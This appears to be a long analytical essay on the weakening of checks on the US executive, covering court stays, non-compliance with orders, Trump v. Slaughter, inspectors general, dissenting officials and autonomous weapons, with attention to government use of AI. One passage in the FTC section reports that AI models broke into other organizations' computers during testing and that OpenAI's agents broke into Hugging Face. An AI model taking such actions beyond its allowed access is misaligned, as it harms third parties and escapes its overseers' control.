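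The executive can ask the Supreme Court for a stay through its emergency docket, where the justices usually rule without oral argument and sometimes without giving reasons. Trump's administration has used the docket often and successfully. GBH (2025) described the Illinois order as one of only a handful of emergency rulings against him. The administration can win a stay and still lose the case, as the Los Angeles ruling shows, but a stay can give it time to act. While a D.C. Circuit stay was in force in May 2025, the administration fired 600 contractors at Voice of America, the government's foreign broadcaster, according to Lawfare.

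Officials may also read a partial stay more broadly than the court intended. In April 2025 a D.C. Circuit panel let the administration lay off CFPB employees whom officials found unnecessary "after a particularized assessment". A week later officials tried to dismiss about 90% of the staff. The district judge stopped them the next day, and the panel then clarified that it had not meant to allow this. Preserving the agency took several rounds of litigation, even though its employees had lawyers and a union. A government that could run such an agency with AI would have more reason to dismiss the staff, and could replace them with software before a court ruled.

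### When the full D.C. Circuit steps in

The D.C. Circuit hears a large share of the suits against federal agencies, and its three-judge panels can reach very different results depending on who is on them. In a Lawfare study, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) identifies three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that had sided with the executive. Morse concludes that the full court will probably rehear Anthropic's challenge too.

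The CFPB litigation is Anthropic's best parallel. In August 2025 Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, who later ruled against Anthropic, voted to remove the limits on layoffs at the agency entirely. In December the full court threw out their decision and agreed to rehear the case (Law&Crime's *'This case will be reheard'*). That also set aside one of the two broad readings of *Dalton*.

Still, we can't calculate a reversal rate from three reversals in eight years without knowing how many pro-executive rulings the full court left in place. On December 2, 2026, for example, it declined to revisit a panel ruling that allowed the administration to expand fast-track deportations. Four judges said that new government disclosures had made the facts behind that ruling out of date, according to *DC Circ. Won't Rehear Expedited Removal Case* (Lotshaw, 2026). Morse's forecast looks more confident than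 this record justifies.

A victory before a full appeals court may not last either. In April 2025 the D.C. Circuit (2025) lifted a stay, letting two fired labor board members return to office while their cases continued. The Supreme Court then suspended the rulings that had reinstated them, as Notice & Comment recounts.

### Does the executive obey?

In the most careful count of disobedience, the Associated Press found 31 lawsuits in the administration's first 15 months in which a district judge ruled that the administration was violating an order (Thanawala, 2026, *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power*). Those were about one in eight of the lawsuits in which a court had blocked its actions, even temporarily. The count covers policy disputes, such as those over layoffs and spending cuts, but not individual immigration cases. Legal scholars and former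 judges could recall at most a few violations over the full terms of other recent administrations.

Other counts define non-compliance more loosely. Just Security includes cases in which a judge was concerned about non-compliance but did not formally find it. A Washington Post analysis, summarized in The Independent's *What order?*, counted judges' accusations that the administration was resisting them, for example by responding slowly or misrepresenting facts.

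| Count | What it includes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Thanawala, to April 2026 | Policy lawsuits in which a district judge found a violation | 31, about 1 in 8 of those where a court had blocked the administration |
| Just Security, to March 2026 | Cases in which judges voiced concern about non-compliance | 34 |
| Just Security, to June 2026 | Immigration detention cases, counted separately | At least 740 |
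| The Independent, July 2025 | Cases in which judges accused the administration of resisting | About 34% of 165 |

These figures overlap, so they can't be added together, and they may be too low. No one keeps a national record of violations in detention cases, and in some New Jersey cases nothing on the public docket showed the violation until the government admitted it, according to Lawfare. In Minnesota, Chief Judge Patrick Schiltz, a George W. Bush appointee, listed 96 orders that the government had violated in 74 cases in a few weeks (Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE and immigration judges refuse to comply with habeas orders*).

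The administration's defenders reply that many of the orders were themselves unlawful. In 15 of the 31 lawsuits that Thanawala counted, a higher court allowed the underlying policy, limited the judge's response to the violation, or both. Will Chamberlain of the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, said officials are "generally complying, appealing and winning". The defenders have a fair point that the district judges may not always have been right, but a party must still obey an order until a court suspends or overturns it. Officials eventually backed down in about a third of the 31 lawsuits.

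Judges can hold officials in contempt and fine or jail them, but the president can pardon criminal contempt. A president who openly disobeys a court also loses some public support, which may be why Trump complied with the tariff and Illinois rulings. Public pressure would be less effective at enforcing orders about AI, because disobedience would be harder to see. Anyone can see whether soldiers have left a city, but a judge who ordered an agency to stop running a classified model on Americans' records would have to rely on the agency's word or its logs to check that it had complied.

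### Court time and AI progress

Courts can move quickly when the facts are public. Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction 23 days after Hegseth signed Anthropic's designation, and a final judgment after 177 days. The case of Rebecca Slaughter, whom Trump dismissed from the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025, ended in the Supreme Court after about 15 months.

| Dispute | First order against the executive | Main ruling | In the meantime |
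|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Guard | 5 days | 80 days, state won | Judge's order kept the Guard from deploying |
| Anthropic, in California | 23 days | 177 days, company won | Injunction protected the company |
| Emergency tariffs | About 4 months | 12 months, importers won | Government kept collecting |
| Slaughter's dismissal | About 4 months | 15 months, president won | She was out of office for most of it |
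| Los Angeles Guard | 5 days | 16 months, state won | Troops deployed until December 2025 |

AI can change a lot in that time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated in May 2026 that the length of task AI can handle, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would grow about 13-fold in 15 months (2^(15/4) ≈ 13). If the best model could manage a one-hour task when a case began, its successors could manage a 13-hour task when the case ended. Task length would grow by a factor of about 2.7 over Lin's 177 days, but by only about 14% over her first 23 days.

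The factor of 13 depends heavily on the doubling time. If capability doubled every seven months, roughly the rate the research group METR found for 2019 to 2025, it would grow by a factor of about four in 15 months. The estimates also come mostly from software and hacking tasks with clear measures of success, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. A model that can do a 13-hour programming task is not thirteen times as useful for intimidating opponents or running a government department as one that can do a one-hour task. Agencies also adopt new models slowly.

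A court order, such as one forbidding an agency to monitor protesters without a warrant, still applies when the agency adopts a better model. AI progress hurts a challenger mainly when the executive can finish something irreversible before the court's first order or while an order is stayed. A court can order the government to refund tariffs, but officials who used a model to learn about a political opponent's private life will still have that information after the court rules against them.

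## Can independent agencies still check the president after Trump v. Slaughter?

Rebecca Slaughter sued to regain her seat on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law. On June 29, 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the president could dismiss her without giving a reason, and they overruled the 1935 precedent that had supported the independence of such agencies. The president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions without giving a reason too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

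How much of a check disappeared depends on how the commissions used their independence. Most of them regulate private companies rather than restrain the president.

### A postmaster and a commissioner

The Constitution sets out how the president appoints senior officials, but apart from impeachment it contains no rule on dismissing them. The Supreme Court addressed this in *Myers v. United States* (1926). Woodrow Wilson had fired Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that a law required. Chief Justice William Howard Taft ruled for the government, reasoning that a president must be able to remove officials "for whom he can not continue to be responsible". But the law required the Senate's consent and didn't limit the president's reasons for firing, so lawyers could still argue about whether Congress could protect officials from being fired without cause.

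That argument reached the Court in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, because he wanted someone friendlier to the New Deal. By law, the president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Humphrey soon died, and the executor of his estate sued for his unpaid salary. The justices ruled unanimously for the estate. They said the FTC exercised "no part of the executive power", because it mainly helped Congress by investigating and filling in the details of laws, and helped the courts by judging cases.

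Congress relied on this ruling in building much of modern government. Within weeks, the House amended the bill creating the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) to give its members the same protection. But the Court's description of the FTC did not last. The commission writes binding rules and takes companies to court, and by 1988 the justices accepted that such powers were at least partly executive. That year, in *Morrison v. Olson*, they still upheld for-cause protection for an independent counsel who investigated crimes by senior officials.

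In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Court struck down the same protection for an agency with a single director. Chief Justice John Roberts suggested in part of his opinion that Congress could fix the problem by giving the bureau several heads, as the FTC had. Six years later, in *Slaughter*, he held that FTC members could not have the protection either.

### The removals of 2025

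Trump began testing the precedent soon after he took office in January 2025. The Congressional Research Service reports that he has since dismissed dozens of officials whom Congress had protected, and that members of at least eight agencies sued. They included Gwynne Wilcox of the NLRB and Cathy Harris of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees who lose their jobs. In March he fired both of the FTC's Democrats, Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct.

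Lower courts had to follow *Humphrey's Executor*, so they ordered several officials reinstated, including Wilcox and Harris. In May 2025 the Supreme Court ruled against those two in a short emergency order, *Trump v. Wilcox*, saying the government would probably be able to show that the NLRB exercises "considerable executive power". The order did not overrule *Humphrey's Executor*, but the two women lost that precedent's protection 13 months before the Court abandoned it.

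The D.C. Circuit ruled for Slaughter in September 2025, reasoning that *Humphrey's Executor* must still protect FTC commissioners because Humphrey had been one. The Supreme Court suspended her reinstatement too and took up her case directly. According to ABC News' *Supreme Court allows Trump firing of FTC commissioner*, the justices declined to speed up the appeals by Harris and Wilcox, which suggested that they meant to use Slaughter's case to settle the question for more than 50 agencies and government corporations. By the time they ruled, the FTC had only two of its five members, neither of them a Democrat.

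### Whom voters can blame

Roberts started from the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to one person. A president needs assistants to carry out the laws, and they use the president's power and have none of their own. If the president could not dismiss them, they could use that power against his wishes, and voters who disliked the result would not know whom to punish. Roberts quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that dividing the executive among several people "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". James Madison had described the right arrangement as a "chain of dependence", in which junior officials depend on the president and the president depends on the public.

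Roberts also denied that independent agencies were ever free of politics. He argued that an agency that does not have to fear the president has more reason to please the members of Congress who fund it. He quoted a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now one of the three dissenting justices, that made this point.

Other supporters of the ruling go further. *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* (Caruso, 2026), published by the Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian law group, complains that protected officials had "no meaningful check on their power". That is an exaggeration, because judges could overturn the officials' decisions, and presidents named the FTC's chair, influenced its budget and could dismiss commissioners who neglected their duties. The commission's priorities also changed noticeably from one administration to the next.

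Roberts's argument works well for open disputes about policy. In 2024 the FTC tried to ban nearly all agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Workers and employers cared a lot about the outcome, but no one could vote a commissioner out. If the president controls the commission, they at least know which politician to reward or punish.

The argument is much weaker when an act is unlawful or hidden from voters. Voters also cannot remove a second-term president at the next election, because the Twenty-Second Amendment bars him from running again, though they can punish his party. And a president can fire an official for refusing to break the law as easily as for obstructing a lawful policy. Roberts wrote that a president is "not all powerful" and cited cases such as the one over Nixon's tapes. But those limits were enforced by courts, which may act too late.

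### The case for letting Congress design agencies

In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that the Constitution leaves limits on the president's power to fire officials largely to Congress. A president can appoint officials only to offices that Congress has created, and usually only with the Senate's consent. Congress could decide whether the FTC existed, what it did and how long its members served, so in her view it could also require a president to have a good reason for firing them.

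Much of the argument was about 1789, when the first Congress debated who could dismiss the head of the new foreign affairs department. Roberts treated the outcome as proof that Congress cannot limit the president's power to remove officials. Sotomayor replied that the House had decided only whether the Senate must consent to a removal. Her reading is better supported. As she pointed out, even scholars broadly sympathetic to Roberts's view, such as Saikrishna Prakash, have concluded that the first Congress did not settle whether a law could limit the president's removal power.

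Her evidence for early independent agencies is weaker. In 1790 Congress created a five-member commission to manage the national debt. Two members were the chief justice and the vice president, whom the president could not remove from office, but the other three were cabinet secretaries, whom he could fire. In 1887 Congress created the model for the FTC, a commission to regulate railroads whose members all had for-cause protection. More than a dozen presidents accepted such arrangements afterward. Roberts answered that a long practice can still be unconstitutional. In 1983 the Court had struck down the legislative veto, which let Congress cancel executive decisions without passing a law, although Congress had written it into nearly 300 provisions.

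Sotomayor's strongest argument is that Congress gave the agencies broad powers on the understanding that no president would fully control them. The Court has now removed that condition but left the powers in place, which she called a "bait and switch". Roberts replied that Congress had no right to rely on power that belonged to the president. He added that if lawmakers would rather have no FTC than one the president controls, someone could raise that in a later case.

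The dissent also has a weakness, because it sets no clear limit on Congress's power to protect officials from removal. If Congress may protect FTC commissioners because their work calls for impartiality, it could give the same reason for protecting most of the Justice Department. Sotomayor answered that Congress had not tried this in 90 years, and that courts could step in if a law kept the president from doing his constitutional job. That may be good enough in practice, but judges would have only a vague standard to apply.

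Independence also did not guarantee expertise. Justice Neil Gorsuch, concurring with Roberts, noted that Humphrey got his job after a failed run for the Senate, apparently thanks to party loyalty and perhaps to friends in the lumber industry, which the FTC had investigated. Humphrey may have been a check on Roosevelt, but only because he could obstruct policies that voters had just endorsed.

### Why the Federal Reserve is different

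On the same day, the Court ruled 5–4 that Lisa Cook could stay on the board of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, while her lawsuit continues. Trump had declared her removed in August 2025, writing to her that he had reason to believe she might have made false statements on mortgage documents. Federal law lets a president remove a Fed governor only "for cause".

The law firm Paul, Weiss describes several grounds for the ruling in *Trump v. Cook*. The Court held that judges may review a president's dismissal of a Federal Reserve governor and may keep the governor in office in the meantime. It held that "cause" must involve unfitness for the job, so a president cannot use it as a pretext for replacing a governor with someone "more congenial". It also found that Trump had probably skipped a required step. Before removing a governor, a president must explain the evidence, give her some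 way to respond, and set a deadline for her response.

Roberts then explained why the Constitution allowed protection for the Fed but not for the FTC. In 1791 and 1816, Congress set up national banks that operated largely outside the president's control, because politicians who control the money supply can do great damage. Roberts placed the Fed in that tradition. His explanation is sensible as policy but fits poorly with his theory, because if the Constitution's text gives one person all executive power, it is hard to see why a good historical reason should exempt one agency. Sotomayor asked why the same reasoning could not protect other agencies.

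The Fed's constitutional position is stronger than the 5–4 vote makes it look. Of the four dissenters, only Justice Clarence Thomas would have struck down Fed governors' protection from removal. Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch thought the Court should have dealt with the emergency request briefly, months earlier. Amy Coney Barrett objected that the majority had decided too much, and that the lower court's order would stop Trump from removing Fed governor Lisa Cook for mortgage fraud even if he now followed the right procedure (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

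Cook's own position is less secure. The ruling is provisional, as the ABA Journal notes, and the case returns to the lower courts, which may still have to decide whether the accusation is true and whether false statements made before she took office would count as cause. Her term runs until 2038, according to *A President Unbound*, a California Law Review commentary. It is also unclear how far the exception extends. The Fed sets interest rates, but it also supervises banks and can seek penalties of up to $1 million a day. Roberts's history is mostly about money, so it gives less support to independence in that other work.

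The Fed has no say over how the Pentagon or the FBI uses AI. Its independence helps mainly by keeping its supervision of banks, a powerful means of pressure, out of the president's control. A White House that directed bank supervisors could make it hard for a defiant AI company or a political opponent to keep a bank account.

### What the agencies oversee

Several agencies have powers that bear on AI, but most of them have little or no authority over the executive itself.

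| Agency | Where AI comes in | Authority over the executive |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission | AI companies' claims, data practices and mergers | None over federal departments |
| Federal Communications Commission | AI-generated calls and broadcasts | None over the government's own radio use |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | What AI companies tell investors | None over federal departments |
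| National Labor Relations Board | Disputes between AI companies and their staff | None; covers private employers |
| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | Electricity for data centers | Very little |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Reactors that might power data centers | Very little over military uses |
| Equal Employment Opportunity Commission | Hiring software that discriminates | Federal employees' discrimination complaints |
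| Federal Election Commission | Spending on AI-made campaign messages | The president's campaign, but not his official acts |
| Merit Systems Protection Board | Federal workers fired to make way for software | Can order agencies to reinstate staff |

Gorsuch and Sotomayor both described what independent agencies do to show how much power was at stake, mentioning markets, toys, chemical accidents, workplaces and the airwaves. Neither gave an example of an agency that had stopped a president from using a technology. Neither was writing a history, so the omission is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the agencies' limited legal power over a president's use of technology. The closest exception is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism surveillance but can only advise.

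The dissent's best example of an independent official who checked the executive from within is the comptroller of the Treasury, who more than two centuries ago decided whether claims on public money were valid. Thomas Jefferson wrote as president that he had "no right to interfere in the least" with those decisions, and that the comptroller would no more take his orders than a Supreme Court justice would. An official with that kind of power over payments might be able to stop an unlawful AI program, which the FTC never could.

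Even before *Slaughter*, agencies did not always use the independence they had. When Trump told every federal agency in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission complied. A 2025 executive order had already extended White House review of proposed regulations to many independent agencies. The ruling therefore removed less of a check on the president's own use of AI than its constitutional importance might suggest.

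The indirect loss is larger. Suppose an AI company promised the public that its models would not monitor Americans, but its government contract allowed such monitoring. The FTC can sue companies for deceptive practices, so an independent commission could have investigated the promise even without power over the agency doing the monitoring. Commissioners who tried that now would know that the president could fire them the same day. Even an independent commission would have had trouble obtaining a classified contract, and the FTC has never brought such a case.

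Bipartisan commissions also made secrecy harder. A commissioner in the minority could see internal documents, vote no and publish her reasons. The rules requiring bipartisan membership are still law, but as Sotomayor observed, a president can get around them by firing every commissioner from the other party.

### The FTC inquiry and the Super Intelligence Force

An FTC official confirmed on September 30, 2026, that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. The inquiry concerns the safety of their models. According to Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*, it had been under way for weeks. It began before OpenAI disclosed that its software agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

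A consumer protection agency has good reasons to look into this industry. In 2026, models from both companies broke into other organizations' computers during testing. There is no public evidence that the White House ordered the inquiry or is using it to punish anyone. But one of the inquiry's targets is also fighting the administration in court, and after *Slaughter* the president can fire any commissioner who closes the investigation or pursues it too gently. In *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), Gibson Dunn expects the ruling to give the White House more direct influence over the FTC's consumer protection work. Even a fair inquiry may frighten a company that has to negotiate with the Pentagon at the same time.

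Four days after the FTC official's confirmation, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force (Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar*). The FTC's chairman serves on it under Clayton, alongside Emil Michael of the Pentagon. A joint group helps because officials who deal with AI companies separately can easily work at cross purposes. Presidents also chose the FTC's chair long before *Slaughter*, so a chairman who cooperates with the White House is not new.

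The rest of the commission can no longer safely object. The chairman leads an inquiry that can compel companies to hand over confidential documents. He also sits with an intelligence chief and a Pentagon official whose departments want those companies' products. Federal law restricts what the FTC may do with such documents, and nothing suggests that it has shared them improperly. But if someone at the commission thought it was about to do so, only officials whom the president can dismiss would have the authority to stop it.

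### The powers that remain

Gorsuch was the member of the majority most worried about the ruling's consequences. Congress gave these agencies power to write rules, judge cases and enforce the law, and the president now controls all three powers. He imagined a business out of favor with the White House that survives an investigation by one agency, then faces a new rule from another and a prosecution by a third. He also recalled that in September 2025 the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission objected to a late-night host's remarks and told broadcasters, "we can do this the easy way or the hard way." That happened nine months before *Slaughter*, so the agency's formal independence did not prevent it.

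Cheap AI labor would make this concentration of power more useful to a president who wanted to target opponents. Gorsuch cited an estimate from the early 1990s that the government could enforce more than 300,000 federal regulations through criminal law, far more than investigators could check against one company by hand. A model checking them would make mistakes, and prosecutors would still need evidence that could persuade a jury, but an investigation can do harm even if the case never reaches a jury.

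Gorsuch wants the courts to shrink agencies' powers by enforcing limits on how much lawmaking Congress can delegate and by sending more disputes to juries. Companies could further that aim by arguing that an agency cannot keep its powers without the independence Congress attached to them, a question the Court left open. If they won, a president would have fewer powers to abuse, but a regulator acting in good faith would also have fewer powers over AI companies.

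Congress could take the powers back, but the president could veto the bill. The Congressional Research Service also suggests procedural limits, such as requiring a minimum number of members for a commission to act, or more than a bare majority to approve a decision. These limits might preserve some influence for the minority party, provided the law also kept the president from filling every seat with allies.

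The Federal Election Commission shows the drawback. It has six seats, no party may hold more than three, and major decisions need four votes. This makes it hard for one party to turn the commission against the other. But a president whose own campaign had broken the rules would benefit if the commission could not reach four votes, and he could cause that by firing members and not replacing them.

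## Who inside the executive branch can refuse or report an order?

Staff in the ordinary departments see far more of what a president does than members of independent commissions did. They draft legal opinions, run databases and operate weapons, and any of them can refuse an order, resign over it or report it. Since January 2025 the administration has made many of them easier to remove.

### Inspectors general

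Congress created inspectors general after Watergate to put independent auditors inside the departments. On January 24, 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed 17 of them. AccessWDUN (2025) reported that the dismissals covered all but two cabinet agencies, and that each inspector general received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities".

Before dismissing an inspector general, a president must by law give Congress 30 days' notice and a substantive reason. Congress tightened that law in 2022, after Trump fired two inspectors general in 2020, according to The Washington Times (2025). This time he gave no notice, and eight of the dismissed officials sued. Judge Ana Reyes found in September 2025 that Trump had almost undoubtedly broken the law (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Storch v. Hegseth*). She still refused to reinstate them, because he could notify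 Congress and dismiss them again a month later. She wrote that losing 30 days at work "is not irreparable harm" (Bloomberg Law, *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025)).

Reyes paused the case until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*. The case resumed in July 2026, and both sides prepared to ask for a ruling without a trial. The officials could receive at most back pay. The government may now argue that Congress cannot require even notice and a reason.

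Inspector general offices still function. In December 2025 the Pentagon's acting inspector general reported that Defense Secretary Hegseth had broken department policy by sending details of planned strikes in Yemen over Signal, a commercial messaging app, and could have endangered American pilots. Hegseth declined to be interviewed and kept his job. An inspector general can uncover misconduct and publish the findings but cannot punish it. The defense secretary can halt an inspector general's inquiry on national security grounds, though Congress must be told within 30 days. A secretary could easily use this power to stop an inquiry into a classified AI program.

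Federal employees can also report wrongdoing to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation against whistleblowers. Trump fired its head, Hampton Dellinger, in February 2025 without explanation. A district judge ruled the firing unlawful, but the D.C. Circuit let it take effect within days, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cleared to Oust Head of Whistleblower Office for Now*. Dellinger then dropped his case.

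### Lawyers

Lawyers can object earlier than inspectors, because departments usually want a legal opinion before they act. The best-known success came in March 2004, when Justice Department lawyers concluded that part of George W. Bush's secret surveillance program was unlawful. The White House renewed the program without the department's approval. The deputy attorney general, the FBI director and several others prepared to resign, and Bush changed the program. The officials who led the objection were political appointees whom he could have fired that day, so officials sometimes object even without job protection. But within months the government resumed the disputed collection of internet records, this time with a secret court's permission, and the public did not learn about the program until December 2005.

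Military lawyers, called judge advocates, advise commanders on targets, detention and the use of troops. A federal statute forbids anyone in the Pentagon to interfere with the independent advice of the services' top lawyers, but it does not protect their jobs. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he was replacing the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. He told reporters he did not want them to be "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief". Later that year he approved lending up to 600 military lawyers to the Justice Department as temporary immigration judges.

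Commanders reasonably complain that legal review can be slow. In September 2026 Hegseth told his department to finish legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. This creates a useful record, but it may also make junior lawyers hesitate to say no.

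### Soldiers

American service members must obey lawful orders and may refuse unlawful ones. Military law presumes that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. Obeying such an order is not a defense if a person of ordinary sense would have known it was unlawful. A military court applied this standard when it convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering villagers in 1968 at My Lai, Vietnam.

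The duty to disobey is clearest for atrocities. In other cases, a soldier who refuses an order takes a risk, because a military judge decides afterward whether the order was lawful. In 1995 an Army medic, Michael New, refused to wear United Nations insignia on a mission to Macedonia because he thought the deployment was illegal. The Army convicted him, and the courts declined to rule on whether the deployment was legal, treating that as a political question. A California guardsman who refused to go to Los Angeles in June 2025 might also have had no defense, even though the appeals court's ruling 16 months later would have supported his view of the law.

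Even stating the rule became risky. In November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress, all veterans of the military or intelligence agencies, released a video telling service members that they could refuse illegal orders. Trump accused them of sedition. Hegseth tried to reduce the retirement rank of one of them, Senator Mark Kelly, but a judge blocked him in February 2026.

Advanced AI makes it harder to recognize a patently illegal order. An order to shoot a prisoner is plainly criminal, while an order to run a model on a set of phone records could be lawful or unlawful depending on where the records came from, which the analyst may not know.

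### Career officials

The federal civilian workforce lost a net 249,000 of its roughly 2.4 million employees in 2025, or about a tenth. Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, said that about 317,000 left and 68,000 joined. Most left voluntarily, many by accepting an offer of several months' pay. Fewer people now see how departments use AI, though there is no good evidence that AI replaced most of those who left.

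The administration has also weakened job protections for the senior staff who remain. A career official normally has a right to notice, a chance to respond and an appeal before losing the job. In February 2026, OPM created Schedule Policy/Career, a category of employees whom agencies can dismiss at will. OPM expected to move about 50,000 people, or 2% of the workforce, into it (Luhby 2026, *Trump administration plans to reclassify 50,000 federal workers*).

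On June 3 Trump removed job protections from only about 8,000 federal workers. The Spokesman-Review's *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 senior federal workers* reports that 97% of them were at or above GS-15, near the top of the federal pay scale. They make up less than half a percent of the workforce, but the government had only about 4,000 political appointees before, so the order roughly triples the number of senior officials it can fire at will. FedScoop's *Nearly 8,000 federal positions lose workforce protections under Trump order* reports that the 8,000 include several chief information officers, who run departments' computer systems, and others who work on data and AI. Those officials would be well placed to notice an improper use of AI.

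The number may grow, since by August the State Department was looking for more jobs to reclassify (Heckman, 2026, *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers*). More than 50 Democratic lawmakers have asked for more information about who is affected, because the administration has published little about it (Wagner, 2026, *More than 50 Dem lawmakers demand more Schedule F transparency*). Unions and advocacy groups are challenging the category in court.

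The administration has also fired some employees who still have protection, citing only the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution. In October 2026 Judge Jesse Furman in New York ruled that such firings violate civil service law and the separation of powers. He wrote that the government's theory would "unsettle the very equilibrium" of the constitutional system (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*). Other judges may disagree. CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* describes an appeal over two fired immigration judges that could affect many more workers.

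Intelligence officers usually have weaker job protection than other civil servants, but courts have made their agencies follow the rules that do exist. In July 2026, a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence could not fire 19 officers who had worked on diversity programs without first letting them appeal and seek other posts. The dissenting judge thought Congress had given intelligence directors "unfettered discretion" so that courts would stay out of such decisions (Blaze News' *No slaughter for the CIA's DEI office — yet* (2026)).

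### What refusals have achieved

Since January 2025, several officials have refused an order or left in a dispute over one. The table lists prominent cases from court records and press reports.

| Official | What they resisted | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| David Lebryk, senior Treasury official, January 2025 | Giving Elon Musk's cost-cutting team access to federal payment systems | He retired; the team got access, which a judge later restricted for a time |
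| Danielle Sassoon and at least six other prosecutors, February 2025 | Dropping corruption charges against New York's mayor, Eric Adams | They resigned; their superiors asked a judge to drop the case, and he did so permanently |
| Michelle King, acting head of Social Security, February 2025 | Giving Musk's team access to personal records | She left; the Supreme Court allowed access in June |
| Erez Reuveni, Justice Department lawyer, April 2025 | Signing a brief that called a wrongly deported man a terrorist | The department fired him; the man returned to the US in June after courts intervened |
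| Erik Siebert, federal prosecutor in Virginia, September 2025 | Charging Letitia James, New York's attorney general | Trump forced him out; his successor obtained an indictment, which a judge dismissed |
| Alvin Holsey, admiral commanding US forces in Latin America, late 2025 | Strikes on suspected drug boats, about which he reportedly had concerns | He retired early; the strikes continued |

In every case the executive found someone else to carry out the order, so none of these officials stopped one alone. Refusal helped most when the order still needed approval from somebody outside the executive. The Justice Department wanted to drop the charges against Adams while keeping the option to bring them back. Sassoon had objected in writing that the deal looked like an exchange for Adams's help with immigration enforcement. Judge Dale Ho wrote that "everything here smacks of a bargain" and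 dismissed the charges permanently so that nobody could hold them over the mayor. The case against James failed because Trump's chosen replacement for Siebert held the office unlawfully. Two grand juries then declined to indict James again.

Nobody outside the executive had to approve the boat strikes. NBC News reported that the senior military lawyer at Holsey's command doubted their legality and that more senior officials overruled him. The Justice Department had written an opinion that the strikes were lawful. The strikes had killed more than 100 people by the end of 2025. A secret AI program would resemble the strikes more than the Adams case, since the executive could run it without going to a judge or grand jury.

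These cases probably make refusal look weaker than it is, because the public rarely hears about it when an official talks a superior out of an unlawful idea. But many officials comply, as several agencies did within hours when Trump told them to drop Anthropic.

### The administration's case against resistance

Career officials can also use their position to defeat a policy that voters chose. The February rule says agencies need to remove people who "obstruct the democratic process by intentionally subverting Presidential directives". According to WTOP's *Trump plans to reclassify federal workers in policymaking roles, removing job protections* (2026), Kupor similarly told Federal News Network that an employee who will not carry out a lawful policy cannot stay in a job that exists to carry it out. He has said that employees' political views do not matter and that the change is not a loyalty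 test.

There is a real danger that officials will deceive the president. Jim Jeffrey, Trump's envoy for Syria in his first term, said in 2020 that his team had been "playing shell games" to hide from the country's leaders how many troops were there. Officials should not deceive an elected president about where soldiers are, whatever one thinks of the policy. Firing someone under the ordinary rules can also be slow. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, found in 2015 that removing a poor performer could take six months to a year or longer.

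But Jeffrey was a retired diplomat in an appointed post, and Trump could probably have fired him at any time. Removing job protection from career staff would therefore not have prevented his deception. Existing law already allowed agencies to dismiss someone for refusing a lawful order.

Under the new category, nobody outside the agency decides whether a refused order was lawful. Kupor's defense depends on the word "lawful", but an agency that can fire at will never has to show that its order was lawful. Federal law forbids agencies to punish employees for refusing to break the law. That provision does not cover jobs exempted from the ordinary civil service because they involve making policy, which is how the executive order classifies these 8,000. The administration says whistleblower protections will remain, but IBTimes UK's *Trump Strips Protections From 8,000 Federal Workers* points out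 that the agencies doing the firing would also enforce them. A fast appeal limited to whether an order was lawful would answer most of the administration's complaint about delay and still let someone outside the agency decide that question.

### Autonomous weapons and human judgment

The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons determine how many people have a chance to refuse to use force. Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires that their design allow the people in charge to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force.

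The phrase does not require a person to approve each shot. The United States told other governments in 2018 that the appropriate level of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation, and that human judgment does not require manual control. Suppose a commander activates a group of drones for an hour over an area where only enemy tanks should be. The commander has exercised judgment by choosing the place, the time and the type of target, and nobody has to approve each attack. A soldier with doubts could refuse to launch the drones but would have no chance to refuse after that.

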